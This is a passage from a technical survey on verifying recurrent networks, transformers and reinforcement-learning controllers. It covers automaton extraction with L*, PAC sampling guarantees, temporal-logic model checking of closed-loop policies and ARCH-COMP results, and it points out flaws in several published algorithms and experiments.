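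A model checker, which is a program that searches all behaviours of a finite-state system, can easily check a learned automaton $H$ against a property. The user writes the property as a second automaton $A$, which accepts exactly the words the network is allowed to accept. The model checker runs $H$ and $A$ on the same letters and looks for a reachable pair of states in which $H$ accepts and $A$ rejects. If $H$ has 26 states and $A$ has 30, there are at most 780 pairs, and searching them covers words of every length.

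The result is a proof about $H$. It is not guaranteed to hold for the original network, as a proof about a soundly merged network would be, because the original may accept words that $H$ rejects.

### Learning an automaton from queries

Most extraction methods build on L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an unknown set of words through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given word is in the set. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a counterexample, a word that the automaton gets wrong. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained recurrent network to answer these queries. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the word.

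Suppose a network should accept the words over the letters a and b that contain an even number of a's, but training has produced the following:

$$h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1}-x_t),\qquad h_0=2,$$

where $x_t$ is 1 for an a and 0 for a b, and the network accepts if $|h_t-1|>0.5$. The state falls from 2 to 1 to 0 and then stays at 0. The network therefore rejects words with exactly one a and accepts all others. Its shortest mistake is aaa.

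L\* records in a table which words the network accepts. It begins with the empty word, which the network accepts, and tries each letter. The network rejects a, so a must lead to a new state. It accepts b and aa, like the empty word, and rejects ab, like a. Every one-letter extension now matches a known state, so L\* proposes a two-state automaton that changes state on every a and stays in the same state on every b.

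This automaton describes the intended language, and L\* arrived at it after only five runs of the network. A correct network would have given the same five answers, so everything depends on the equivalence query. If the query returns aaa, L\* adds a column for the suffix a:

| Word | On its own | Followed by a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| a | reject | accept |
| aa | accept | accept |

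The word aa no longer matches the empty word and becomes a third state. Its extensions aaa and aab behave like aa, so the next proposed automaton has three states and matches the network exactly.

If some finite automaton matches the network and all answers are correct, L\* finds the smallest such automaton in polynomially many steps. But no algorithm can answer every equivalence query for recurrent networks in general. Asking whether a network agrees with an automaton that rejects every word is equivalent to asking whether the network accepts any word, which Bollig's proof shows is undecidable. Extraction methods must therefore approximate the answers to equivalence queries.

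### Searching the hidden states

Weiss and colleagues divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second automaton. The first hidden state to reach a region represents all the others in it. The method explores this automaton and the proposal from L\* in parallel, shortest words first. If the network and the proposal classify a word differently, that word is a counterexample. If one region corresponds to two different states of the proposal, the method finds a suffix that separates the two states, appends it to the words that led to them, and runs the network on the results. If the proposal misclassifies one of these longer words, that word is a counterexample. Otherwise, the region is too coarse, and the method splits it with a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

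In the example, all hidden states start in one region. The empty word ($h=2$) and the word a ($h=1$) lead to different states of the two-state proposal, and the network's answer matches the proposal's for both, so the method splits the region. If $h=0$ falls on the same side as $h=1$, the word aa causes another split. Each of the three values now has its own region. A third a leaves $h$ at 0 but moves the proposal to its rejecting state. The network's answer now differs from the proposal's, so the method returns aaa as a counterexample.

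Every counterexample is real, because the method checks it against the network. But even when the two automata agree, the network may differ from both, as Weiss and colleagues point out. Of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, 36 ended with an automaton for exactly the target language, and one ended with a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, apply the same search to transformers. They use the vector just before the output layer as the hidden state and extract Moore machines, which are automata whose states can have any label, not only "accept" or "reject". One test language consists of sequences with an odd number of ones. Transformers trained on sequences of 32 symbols labelled only 46% of the last ten positions correctly on sequences of 100 symbols,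 averaged over three training runs. Yet in two of the three runs, the extraction returned the correct machine for this language. That machine would pass model checking even though the transformer fails on long inputs. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. Verification needs the converse, that the transformer has learned the language whenever the method finds the correct machine, and these runs are a counterexample to it.

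*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) approximates the transformer by a deterministic automaton with continuous states, then applies L\* to this automaton. Adriaensen and Maene object that the extracted automaton reflects the internal states of the intermediate model, a recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer.

The search is more convincing as a way of finding errors. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within about five seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepts "25.net". Random sampling found nothing new in 400 seconds. But the search did not produce a usable automaton for this network. Its last automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training set.

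### Random words and the PAC guarantee

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, extract an automaton that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user chooses a probability distribution over words, a tolerated error $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. To answer an equivalence query, the method draws random words and compares the automaton's output with the network's on each.

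The required number of words follows from a short calculation. Suppose the two disagree on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of words, weighted by the distribution. A single random word then fails to reveal this with probability less than $1-\epsilon$, and $n$ independent words all fail with probability at most

$$(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}.$$

This is at most $\delta$ if $n\ge\frac1\epsilon\ln\frac1\delta$. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, 300 words are enough.

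L\* usually asks several equivalence queries, and each is another opportunity to accept a wrong automaton. If query number $i$ gets a failure probability of $\delta/2^i$, these add up to at most $\delta$, and the query needs

$$n_i=\frac1\epsilon\left(\ln\frac1\delta+i\ln2\right)$$

words. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, set both parameters to 0.0005, which gives 16,588 words for the first query and 29,065 for the tenth. The size of the network does not appear in the formula.

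If the last query passes, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the automaton and the network agree except on words with a total probability of at most $\epsilon$. The test can miss rare errors. Suppose a larger version of the example network counts correctly up to 50 a's and accepts every word with more. Random words end with probability 0.1 before each letter, and otherwise the next letter is a or b with equal chance, so the average length is 9. The network is wrong on words with 51, 53, 55 and so on a's, which have a total probability of about 0.00002. A test of 16,588 words misses all of them about 72% of the time. The two-state automaton then passes, and the guarantee still holds because 0.00002 is well below the bound of 0.0005. A sound over-approximation would include these words. The difference matters most if an attacker chooses the inputs, because an attacker need not follow the distribution.

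The choice of distribution also affects what the learner can discover. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses mixed with letters, and gave each extraction 400 seconds. The automata handled parentheses nested two and three deep when random sampling answered the equivalence queries, and both reached a depth of eight with the search through hidden states. The sampler drew letters uniformly, which rarely produces balanced words, so a distribution closer to the training data might have done better.

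*A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (2020) uses PAC sampling to learn a temporal logic formula instead of an automaton. The method allows a few mistakes so that the explanation can be simpler.

### Checking the property during learning

An automaton that matches the network everywhere may be enormous, while a rough one can be enough to expose an error. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore check the property on every proposal:

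1. L\* proposes an automaton $H$.
2. The model checker looks for a word that $H$ accepts and the property forbids. If it finds one, the network runs on that word. If the network accepts it too, the error is real and the procedure stops. Otherwise the word goes to L\* as a counterexample, and L\* makes a new proposal.
3. If the model checker finds no such word, the procedure draws random words, looking for one that the network accepts and $H$ rejects. Any such word goes to L\*. If none turns up, the procedure reports that the property holds.

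In the parity example, the property allows only words with an even number of a's. The first proposed automaton satisfies it, so the procedure tests random words and may find, say, a long word with nine a's that the network accepts. L\* then proposes the three-state automaton, and the model checker extracts the shortest error, aaa.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this procedure on LSTM networks that had learned 30 randomly generated automata with up to 30 states and five letters. They checked 138 properties, with a ten-minute limit for each, and compared the results with those from random testing and from extracting a complete automaton before checking it.

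| Method | Properties with an error found | Average time | Average length of error | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check during learning | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Checking during learning also needed smaller automata than full extraction, with an average of 26 states instead of 319. But random testing found errors in 122 cases, so checking during learning missed at least 13 cases where the network was faulty.

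The comparison with random testing is not quite like for like. Khmelnitsky and colleagues size the random test with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 16.6 million words at these settings. That inequality is designed for estimating an error rate. If a single error is enough to fail the test, the earlier formula gives the same guarantee with about 15,200 words. The random test was therefore far more thorough than it had to be, which helps to explain both its longer running time and its higher number of errors. (The printed formula also swaps the error and the failure probability, but both are 0.0005 here.)

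With either method, a positive answer means that, with high confidence, the words that violate the property have a total probability below $\epsilon$. The automaton makes it quicker to find errors but does not strengthen this guarantee.

The automaton can also show that an error belongs to a larger family. If a bad word's path through the automaton contains a loop, one can repeat the loop and test the longer words on the network. For one network, where the bad word was abcee, repeating abce up to 100 times before the final e gave an error every time. Of the 109 errors, 81 led to such a family, defined as one in which more than 20 of 100 repetitions were also errors.

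In a second experiment, seven networks had learned to recognise chains of contact through which a disease could spread. The property required that neighbours in an accepted chain had met at some time. All three methods found errors in every network. Checking during learning took 0.41 seconds on average with two-state automata, while full extraction took 656 seconds. The errors found by checking during learning were chains of two people, but the valid chains in training had between 5 and 15, so these errors are little evidence of how the networks handle chains of the usual length.

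In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) learn an automaton for only the words that the network accepts and the property forbids. If the property holds, there are no such words, so the automaton needs only a single rejecting state, however complicated the network is. The equivalence query then amounts to random testing. The automaton becomes useful when there are errors, because it describes all of them together.

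### Networks that count

Some networks have no equivalent finite automaton. The one-neuron network of Jacoby and colleagues, $h_t=\max(0,h_{t-1}+x_t)$ with $h_0=0$, is an example if an a adds 1, a b subtracts 1, and the network accepts when the state is 0. After $n$ a's, it takes $n$ b's to return to 0. In any automaton with $k$ states, two of the $k+1$ words consisting only of 0 to $k$ a's must lead to the same state. Suppose they have $i$ and $j$ a's, with $i<j$. If we append $i$ b's to both, the network accepts the first and rejects the second, but the automaton gives the same answer for both. So every $k$-state automaton is wrong about some word with fewer than $2k$ letters.

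L\* may never finish on a network whose language is not regular. Mayr and Yovine therefore limit the number of states and the length of the words. The result can still be a good approximation if deep nesting is rare. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata for balanced parentheses, each proposed automaton was correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one.

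Visibly pushdown grammars are a richer model that can capture the nesting exactly. Every letter is an opening, closing or neutral symbol, and the grammar can match openings with closings at any depth. A 2021 method learns these grammars from recurrent networks by representing words as trees, but its equivalence query needs access to the network's hidden state. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) replaces that query with PAC sampling over random trees, so the method also works on transformers.

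Da Silva and Yovine also found a serious flaw in the original method, which assumes that the network rejects every word with unmatched symbols and never runs the network on such words. When they applied the method to a transformer trained on balanced parentheses, it extracted exactly the right grammar, with two rules. They then ran the transformer on the skipped words, and it accepted 33 of 78. With a version of the method that learns from these answers, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001. These counts do not estimate an error rate, because the words tested depend on how the learning proceeds. But the transformer clearly does not recognise balanced parentheses, and anyone who verified the extracted grammar would have concluded that it does.

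### Large alphabets and numerical inputs

L\* needs a table row for every combination of state and letter. A network that reads an image one row at a time, with 28 black or white pixels per row, has $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) possible letters, and far more if the pixels are shades of grey. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* suggests rounding real-valued inputs to a finite set of values and notes that this often loses little precision.

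Rounding inputs does not work well if the property depends on comparisons. Suppose a network should accept strictly increasing sequences and we round inputs down to one decimal place. The sequences (0.31, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.31) both become the word (0.3, 0.3), so any automaton that reads the rounded inputs is wrong about one of them.

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses register automata, which can store input values and compare them with later ones. To recognise strictly increasing sequences, such an automaton needs only two states and a register for the previous value. The method uses local search to look for an automaton that fits examples labelled by the network, then tests on random sequences whether the two agree.

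The register automaton also allows robustness checks against changes in length, which an unrolled network cannot represent. Hong and colleagues use a shortest-path problem to check whether any sequence within a given distance of the original gets a different answer. Each node records the automaton's state, the position in the original sequence and the register contents, and the length of an edge is the distance that a change adds. A finite set of register values is enough, because the automaton only compares values. For a fixed number of registers, the check takes polynomial time. If it finds a sequence that changes the automaton's answer, they run the network on that sequence to confirm the error.

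The experiments cover 19 classification tasks, with an LSTM and a transformer for each, and five measures of distance, for 190 combinations in total. The method found confirmed errors in 142 combinations, accepted an automaton as faithful and robust in 38, and was inconclusive in 10. It discarded 1,837 sequences that changed the automaton's answer but not the network's. It found errors in all 38 combinations that used dynamic time warping, a distance that allows parts of a sequence to be stretched, and 36 of these errors involved a sequence of a different length from the original.

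For each candidate automaton, Hong and colleagues drew 600 sequences and allowed at most 30 disagreements. A single test of this size guarantees at least 90% agreement with 95% confidence. But the method may test up to ten candidates, and if each test can be wrong with probability 5%, the guaranteed confidence over all ten is only 50%. About 1,060 sequences per test would raise it to 95%. The robustness guarantee applies only to the automaton, so a small change to the input may alter the network's answer even after the automaton is accepted.

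## Agents with memory and properties over time

A learned automaton describes how a network responds to given input words, but a network that steers a vehicle partly determines its own inputs, because each action changes what it observes next. A verifier must therefore consider the network and its environment together. The properties of interest, such as "the pole never falls over", usually concern whole runs.

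### A network in a loop

At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $o(s_t)$. The policy $r$, which is the network that chooses actions, turns the observation and its hidden state into an action $a_t$ and a new hidden state. The environment then moves on:

$$(a_t,h_{t+1})=r(o(s_t),h_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\in\tau(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\tau(s_t,a_t)$ is the set of possible next states. It has more than one member if wind or another disturbance affects the outcome. Hosseini and colleagues treat the pair $(s_t,h_t)$ as a single state, so the agent and its environment form one large recurrent system. This also works for a feed-forward controller, which has no $h_t$, because $s_t$ still carries over from each step to the next.

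The error recursion for unrolled networks assumed that the allowed inputs at one step do not depend on earlier inputs, an assumption that fails in a loop. The recursion still works when applied to the pair $(s_t,h_t)$, with only outside disturbances counted as inputs.

Interval arithmetic can give very loose bounds even for a simple loop. Suppose a controller moves a cart halfway back to the centre at each step, so $a_t=-0.5s_t$ and $s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t$. If the cart starts in $[-1,1]$, the true range halves at every step. A verifier that bounds the action separately puts it in $[-0.5,0.5]$ and the next position in $[-1.5,1.5]$. After ten steps, its range extends to about 58 in each direction, while the real cart is within 0.001 of the centre. This happens for the same reason as with a skip connection, because the environment adds the network's output to a state that the output depends on.

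*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes stepwise verification, which checks one decision at a time, from multi-step verification, which follows the agent's interaction with its environment over several decisions. A stepwise check is an ordinary verification query. For example, it might check that if a robot's sensors show an obstacle directly ahead, a small amount of sensor noise cannot make the policy choose "forward". An agent can pass every such check and still crash, because small errors add up over many steps. Yet only three entries in the survey's table of methods are multi-step.

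### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of infinite runs. In the version that Hosseini and colleagues use, the basic statements are linear inequalities about the environment's state. Three operators connect them to time:

- "Always $\varphi$" ($\Box\varphi$) requires $\varphi$ to hold at every step. In the Cart Pole task, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and "always $|x|\le1$" keeps the cart within 1 of the centre.
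- "Eventually $\varphi$" ($\Diamond\varphi$) requires $\varphi$ to hold at some step. For an agent that has to swing a pendulum upright, "eventually $y\ge0.9$" means that the free end gets close to its highest point, $y=1$.
- "$\psi$ until $\varphi$" ($\psi\,\mathcal U\,\varphi$) requires $\varphi$ to hold at some step and $\psi$ to hold at every step before that. For a spacecraft, "speed at most 2 until height 0" demands a slow descent and also demands that the craft lands.

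Operators can be nested. "Eventually always $\varphi$" means that $\varphi$ holds at every step from some point on, while "always eventually $\varphi$" means that $\varphi$ holds infinitely often, possibly with gaps. A system satisfies a formula if every run from every allowed starting state does.

A finite run can refute "always $\varphi$" by reaching a step where $\varphi$ fails, but it cannot refute "eventually $\varphi$", because $\varphi$ might still hold at a later step. If all runs reach $\varphi$ within ten steps, a ten-step search proves "eventually $\varphi$". A ten-step search alone cannot prove "always $\varphi$", because $\varphi$ might fail later.

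### Checking a fixed number of steps

An LTL formula that covers only a fixed number of steps reduces to inequalities at particular steps, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A solver can then decide whether the formula holds if the network and the environment are both piecewise linear. Physical environments rarely are, so Hosseini and colleagues replace the trigonometric functions in theirs with piecewise-linear approximations. A proof about the approximate environment applies to the original only if the approximate environment also includes the approximation error.

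Their first method, bound propagation through time, passes a box from step to step as it does for a recurrent network alone, but the box also covers the environment's state. At the last step, it must check that $c\cdot s\le d$ holds everywhere in the box from $\ell$ to $u$. The published algorithm tests only whether $c\cdot\ell\le d$ and $c\cdot u\le d$, which is sound only if all the coefficients in $c$ have the same sign. For example, for the condition $s_1-s_2\le0.5$ on the box $[0,1]^2$, both tested corners give 0, so the algorithm accepts, but $s_1-s_2$ equals 1 at $(1,0)$. The correct test evaluates $c\cdot s$ using the upper limit wherever the coefficient is positive and the lower limit wherever it is negative. The bounds on single angles and positions in the experiments do not trigger this error.

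If the boxes are too coarse, the second method encodes all steps exactly in a mixed-integer linear program. It builds the program recursively, adding the constraints for step $t$ to those for step $t-1$, without first constructing an unrolled network. Before the solver starts, the method again uses the boxes to remove the switches of stable ReLUs, a step called adaptive splitting.

Hosseini and colleagues write that it is enough to check one inequality at a single time step, one after another. When a property joins inequalities with "or", this can fail to prove it even though it is true. Suppose every run reaches a target within two steps, but some runs are in the target only at step 1 and others only at step 2. Checking each step separately fails both times. A search for a single run that misses the target at both steps would find none, which would prove the property.

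The main timing experiment uses Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags in uncertain wind. The policy has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, and the property limits the craft's angle at step $t$. The table gives the times in seconds for a limit of $\pi/30$. The first method is RNSVerify, the unrolling tool that Akintunde and colleagues published in 2019, and the second is an earlier direct encoding by Hosseini and Lomuscio.

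| Steps | Explicit unrolling | Direct encoding | Direct encoding with bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Most of the improvement at five steps comes from avoiding the explicit unrolling. Hosseini and colleagues say that bound propagation speeds up the direct encoding by around an order of magnitude at larger numbers of steps, but their figures show a factor of 3.5 to 4 at ten steps and less at five to nine. The very large gains are at the first few steps, where the boxes alone settle the query. (The boxes settle three steps at $\pi/30$ but only two at the other limits, $\pi/20$ and $\pi/10$. A box that proves a tight limit also proves a looser one, so the columns may be in the wrong order. The speed-ups are similar in all three.)

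### Runs that never end

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, as it is for recurrent networks on their own. Hosseini and colleagues therefore combine several methods, each of which may return "unknown".

One way to refute "eventually $\varphi$" is to find a lasso, a run that returns to one of its earlier states without satisfying $\varphi$. Both the environment's state and the policy's hidden state must match their earlier values. The policy then chooses the same actions as before, and the environment may respond in the same way, so the loop can repeat forever.

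The published algorithm for this is also too permissive. It computes the set of states that runs can reach at each step without having satisfied $\varphi$, and reports a lasso as soon as the sets for two steps overlap. For example, suppose the system $z_{t+1}=z_t+1$ starts anywhere in $[0,2]$ and the property is "eventually $z\ge10$". At step 1 the state lies in $[1,3]$, which overlaps the starting set, so the algorithm reports a refutation. But every run satisfies the property, and none returns to an earlier value. The sets overlap because one run can arrive where a different run started. The fix is to describe a single run in the program and require its states at two steps to be equal.

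Overlaps are likely in the pendulum experiment because the starting position is uncertain. If the implementation used the printed test, some of its refutations could be wrong.

To verify "always $\varphi$", the tool searches for an inductive invariant in two ways. The minimal search collects the states reachable at each step, starting from step 0, and stops when a step adds no new states. The maximal search starts from all states, reachable or not, and follows them forward. If all the states it reaches after $k$ steps satisfy $\varphi$, then every run satisfies $\varphi$ from step $k$ on, and the tool only needs to check the first $k$ steps separately.

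A small example shows why both are useful. Let

$$s_{t+1}=0.5s_t+w_t,\qquad w_t\in[-0.1,0.1],\qquad s_0=0,$$

with $[-1,1]$ as the set of all conceivable states, and let the property be "always $|s|\le0.5$". The minimal search never stops, for the same reason that the search for polytope invariants may not: its intervals approach $[-0.2,0.2]$ but grow at every step. The maximal search shrinks $[-1,1]$ to $[-0.6,0.6]$ and then to $[-0.4,0.4]$, which proves the property after two steps. If $s_0$ could be anything in $[-0.5,0.5]$, the minimal search would succeed at once, because the next interval, $[-0.35,0.35]$, lies inside the first.

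The table shows which methods can settle which properties, according to Hosseini and colleagues. "Bounded search" means checking all runs up to a fixed number of steps. The last row covers a fourth operator, "$\psi$ releases $\varphi$", which requires $\varphi$ to hold up to and including the first step at which $\psi$ holds, or forever if $\psi$ never does.

| Property | Methods that can prove it | Methods that can refute it |
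|---|---|---|
| always $\varphi$ | invariant | bounded search |
| eventually $\varphi$ | bounded search | lasso, invariant |
| $\psi$ until $\varphi$ | bounded search | bounded search, lasso, invariant |
| $\psi$ releases $\varphi$ | bounded search, invariant | bounded search, lasso |

An invariant showing that $\varphi$ never holds refutes "eventually $\varphi$". This works even for a run that approaches a limit without ever repeating a state, and so has no lasso. Refuting "releases" doesn't require a lasso, because a finite run in which $\varphi$ fails before $\psi$ has held is already a counterexample.

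### Experiments on unbounded properties

In Cart Pole, the property required the pole's angle to stay at most $\epsilon$ and the cart to stay within 1 of the centre forever. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, Hosseini and colleagues report proofs for all four values of $\epsilon$, each in under 12 seconds. A policy with a single layer of 16 violated the property every time, and the tool found each violation in about two seconds. A policy with a layer of 32 neurons was much harder to analyse.

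Some details of these results are inconsistent. For the 32-neuron policy, the minimal search found an invariant at step 3 when $\epsilon=\pi/40$. That invariant consists of the reachable states and does not depend on $\epsilon$, so the search should also have settled the other three values by step 3. Two of them instead reached the 10,000-second time limit at step 9. For the two-layer policy, the maximal search produced three of the proofs after a single step. But the cart's position can range up to 4.8, and no single push brings a stationary cart from there to within 1 of the centre. Perhaps the experiments used a smaller set of states than the paper describes. The printed formula also limits the angle on one side only, so a pole that falls the other way does not violate it.

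The pendulum experiment tested the property "eventually $y\ge1-\epsilon$" for three policies, searching up to 20 steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. For the policy with two layers of 10 neurons, three of the four searches timed out.

The same framework covers several agents by including all their hidden states in the joint state. In Simple Spread, two or four agents have to spread out over a set of landmarks. Each agent has two recurrent layers of 8 neurons. Hosseini and colleagues checked, within a limited number of steps, whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

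In the printed results, the agent always reaches a landmark and stays there, but does not always keep returning to one. These results contradict each other, because staying at a landmark counts as returning to it, with or without a step limit. The formulas were probably swapped, since the text introduces the two properties in the opposite order. If so, the agent always keeps returning to a landmark but does not always stay there.

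### Hidden states that cannot occur

Exact encodings consider only hidden states that some real run produces, but they need a model of the environment and become very slow after a few steps. A verifier could avoid both problems by checking one decision at a time. In Marzari and colleagues' formulation for recurrent policies, the verifier checks whether any feasible hidden state would make the policy choose an unsafe action given the current observation. A hidden state is feasible if some history of interaction can lead to it.

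The hard part is describing the feasible hidden states. Suppose two hidden neurons remember on which side the agent last saw an obstacle:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

At most one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is positive at any time, so the feasible hidden states form two line segments that meet at the origin. The smallest box around these segments is the square $[0,1]^2$, which includes the point $(1,1)$, representing an obstacle seen on both sides at once. If the policy drives forward only when $h_1+h_2>1.5$, a verifier that uses the box reports a danger that cannot arise. A real network has many more neurons, and training creates dependencies among them that nobody has written down.

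Earlier approaches either convert the recurrent policy into a finite-state controller or assume that the environment's dynamics are known. Marzari and colleagues point out that the number of abstract states can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state or the number of steps.

### Estimating how often a policy fails

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* estimates the share of feasible hidden states that lead to a bad action, instead of giving a proof. Computing this share exactly, as a volume, is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many true/false assignments satisfy a 3SAT formula. The hardness argument uses a single step with a fixed observation, so the hidden state is the only remaining input. The problem is then to compute the volume of inputs for which a feed-forward network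 gives a bad output. A network can encode a formula so that this volume gives the number of satisfying assignments. The argument treats every hidden state as feasible, so the problem is hard even when there is no need to work out which states are feasible.

The paper's method, RNN-ProVe, uses a learned classifier and random sampling:

1. While the policy is being trained, record which hidden states occur in which states of the environment.
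2. Train a classifier that takes a state and a hidden state and predicts whether the combination is feasible.
3. For a state of interest, draw random hidden states and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on the accepted hidden states and count how often it chooses a bad action.

The sample sizes follow from Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate a proportion to within $\epsilon$, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, it is enough to draw

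$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

independent samples. RNN-ProVe applies this twice, once to the accepted hidden states and once to the examples that measure the classifier's error rate. It then adds the two sampling errors to the measured error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of the test examples and each sampling error may be 2%, the total is 5%. For an overall confidence of 99.9%, each of the two samples then needs about 10,400 members.

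In the first experiments, agents cross a grid and see only the neighbouring cells. About a fifth of the cells contain obstacles, and any action that leads to a collision is a violation. The baseline adapts POPQORN's linear bounds to compute the share of violations exactly, using the same classifier. "Unfiltered" sampling accepts every random hidden state. All figures are averages over ten policies, and both sampling methods used a million samples.

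| Grid | GRU neurons | Baseline | Time | Unfiltered | RNN-ProVe | Stated error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 | 1.43% | 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0% | 0.03 s |
| 8×8 | 8 | 13.01% | 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05% | 0.02 s |
| 16×16 | 12 | over 45 min | | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61% | 0.02 s |

As the unfiltered column shows, using a box of hidden states overstates the share of violations on the smallest grid by a factor of almost 17. That grid was small enough to determine the feasible hidden states exactly, and the baseline then gave 1.44%, which supports the classifier there. The larger grids have no such check. Agreement with the baseline on the 8×8 grid confirms only the sampling, because both methods rely on the same classifier.

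The guarantee is statistical, so even an estimate of 0% would not prove that the agent never collides. It also depends on the classifier more than the stated error suggests. On the largest grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64% of the test examples and accepted 12.7% of the random hidden states. If its error rate is the same on random hidden states, the worst case is that every mistake is a rejected feasible state that leads to a collision. The guarantee is supposed to cover this case, but the true share of violations would then be about 12%, far outside the stated range of 0.79% plus or minus 2.61 percentage points.

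The guarantee's stated target also differs from what the procedure estimates. The paper defines the target as the volume of violating feasible states divided by the volume of the whole hidden space. This ratio is zero for every policy in the example with two line segments, because the feasible states have no area, and in the experiments, because observations are discrete and an episode of limited length can produce only finitely many hidden states. The procedure instead estimates the share of violations among the hidden states that the classifier accepts. It gives all accepted states equal weight, so the result is not the probability of a collision in normal operation, where some histories are much more common than others.

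In a second experiment, two agents had to push a box at the same moment. RNN-ProVe estimated violation rates of 1.18% on a 10×10 grid and 1.73% on a 20×20 grid. It evaluates each agent separately and reports the worse result, which can understate the risk to the team. If two agents each fail independently in 1% of cases, at least one of them fails in about 2%.

### Closed-loop verification in practice

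The annual ARCH competition tests tools on neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. Almost all the systems evolve in continuous time, and the controller typically reads the state at regular intervals and holds its output constant in between. The tools therefore need a method for differential equations as well as one for the network. CROWN-Reach, for example, symbolically combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with polynomial approximations of the system's motion, which preserves the dependence between the state and the controller's output.

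The table counts the results that three of the tools listed.

| Tool | Variants | Property proved | Property refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The fourth tool, immrax, listed six results, but it models the controller as reacting continuously, which changes some of the answers. For example, a pendulum controller that the other three tools proved safe violates its specification under continuous control.

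All the properties have a time limit, and the longest covers 40 seconds. The controllers have at most five hidden layers and no more than about a thousand neurons, but some of the benchmarks are still difficult. One requires a controller to balance a pole on a cart and keep it almost motionless between seconds 8 and 10. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis has to cover 500 control steps. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each dimension of the set of starting states to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the volume, and CROWN-Reach did not produce an answer. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the many control steps make the enclosures too loose.

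In another benchmark, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the docking target. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grows explosively, and no tool has solved the full problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

Training makes a large difference to verification time here too. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinarily trained controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, but 2.3 seconds to verify a controller of the same size, for the same task, that was trained on whole sets of states.

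None of the controllers is a recurrent network. Only VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend, stores anything. It chooses among nine feed-forward networks, one for each possible previous instruction. The previous instruction is therefore a hidden state with nine possible values, and a verifier can consider each value separately. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that only one instruction is possible, so it doesn't have to follow several networks at once. Neither option is available for a recurrent policy, because its hidden state is a vector of real numbers.

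The VerticalCAS specification lets the pilot choose among up to three accelerations at each of ten steps, which gives up to $3^{10}=59{,}049$ sequences. The competition also allows tools to use a fixed rule instead, under which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The three tools in the table all used such rules, so their positive results do not cover every choice the pilot could make.

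## Transformers and state-space models

A recurrent network must compress everything it has read into one hidden state. A transformer instead keeps a vector $z_j$ for every position in its input and lets the positions read from each other through self-attention. From each vector, an attention head computes a query $q_j=W_Qz_j$, a key $k_j=W_Kz_j$ and a value $v_j=W_Vz_j$. Position $i$ then compares its query with all the keys and averages the values:

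$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j.$$

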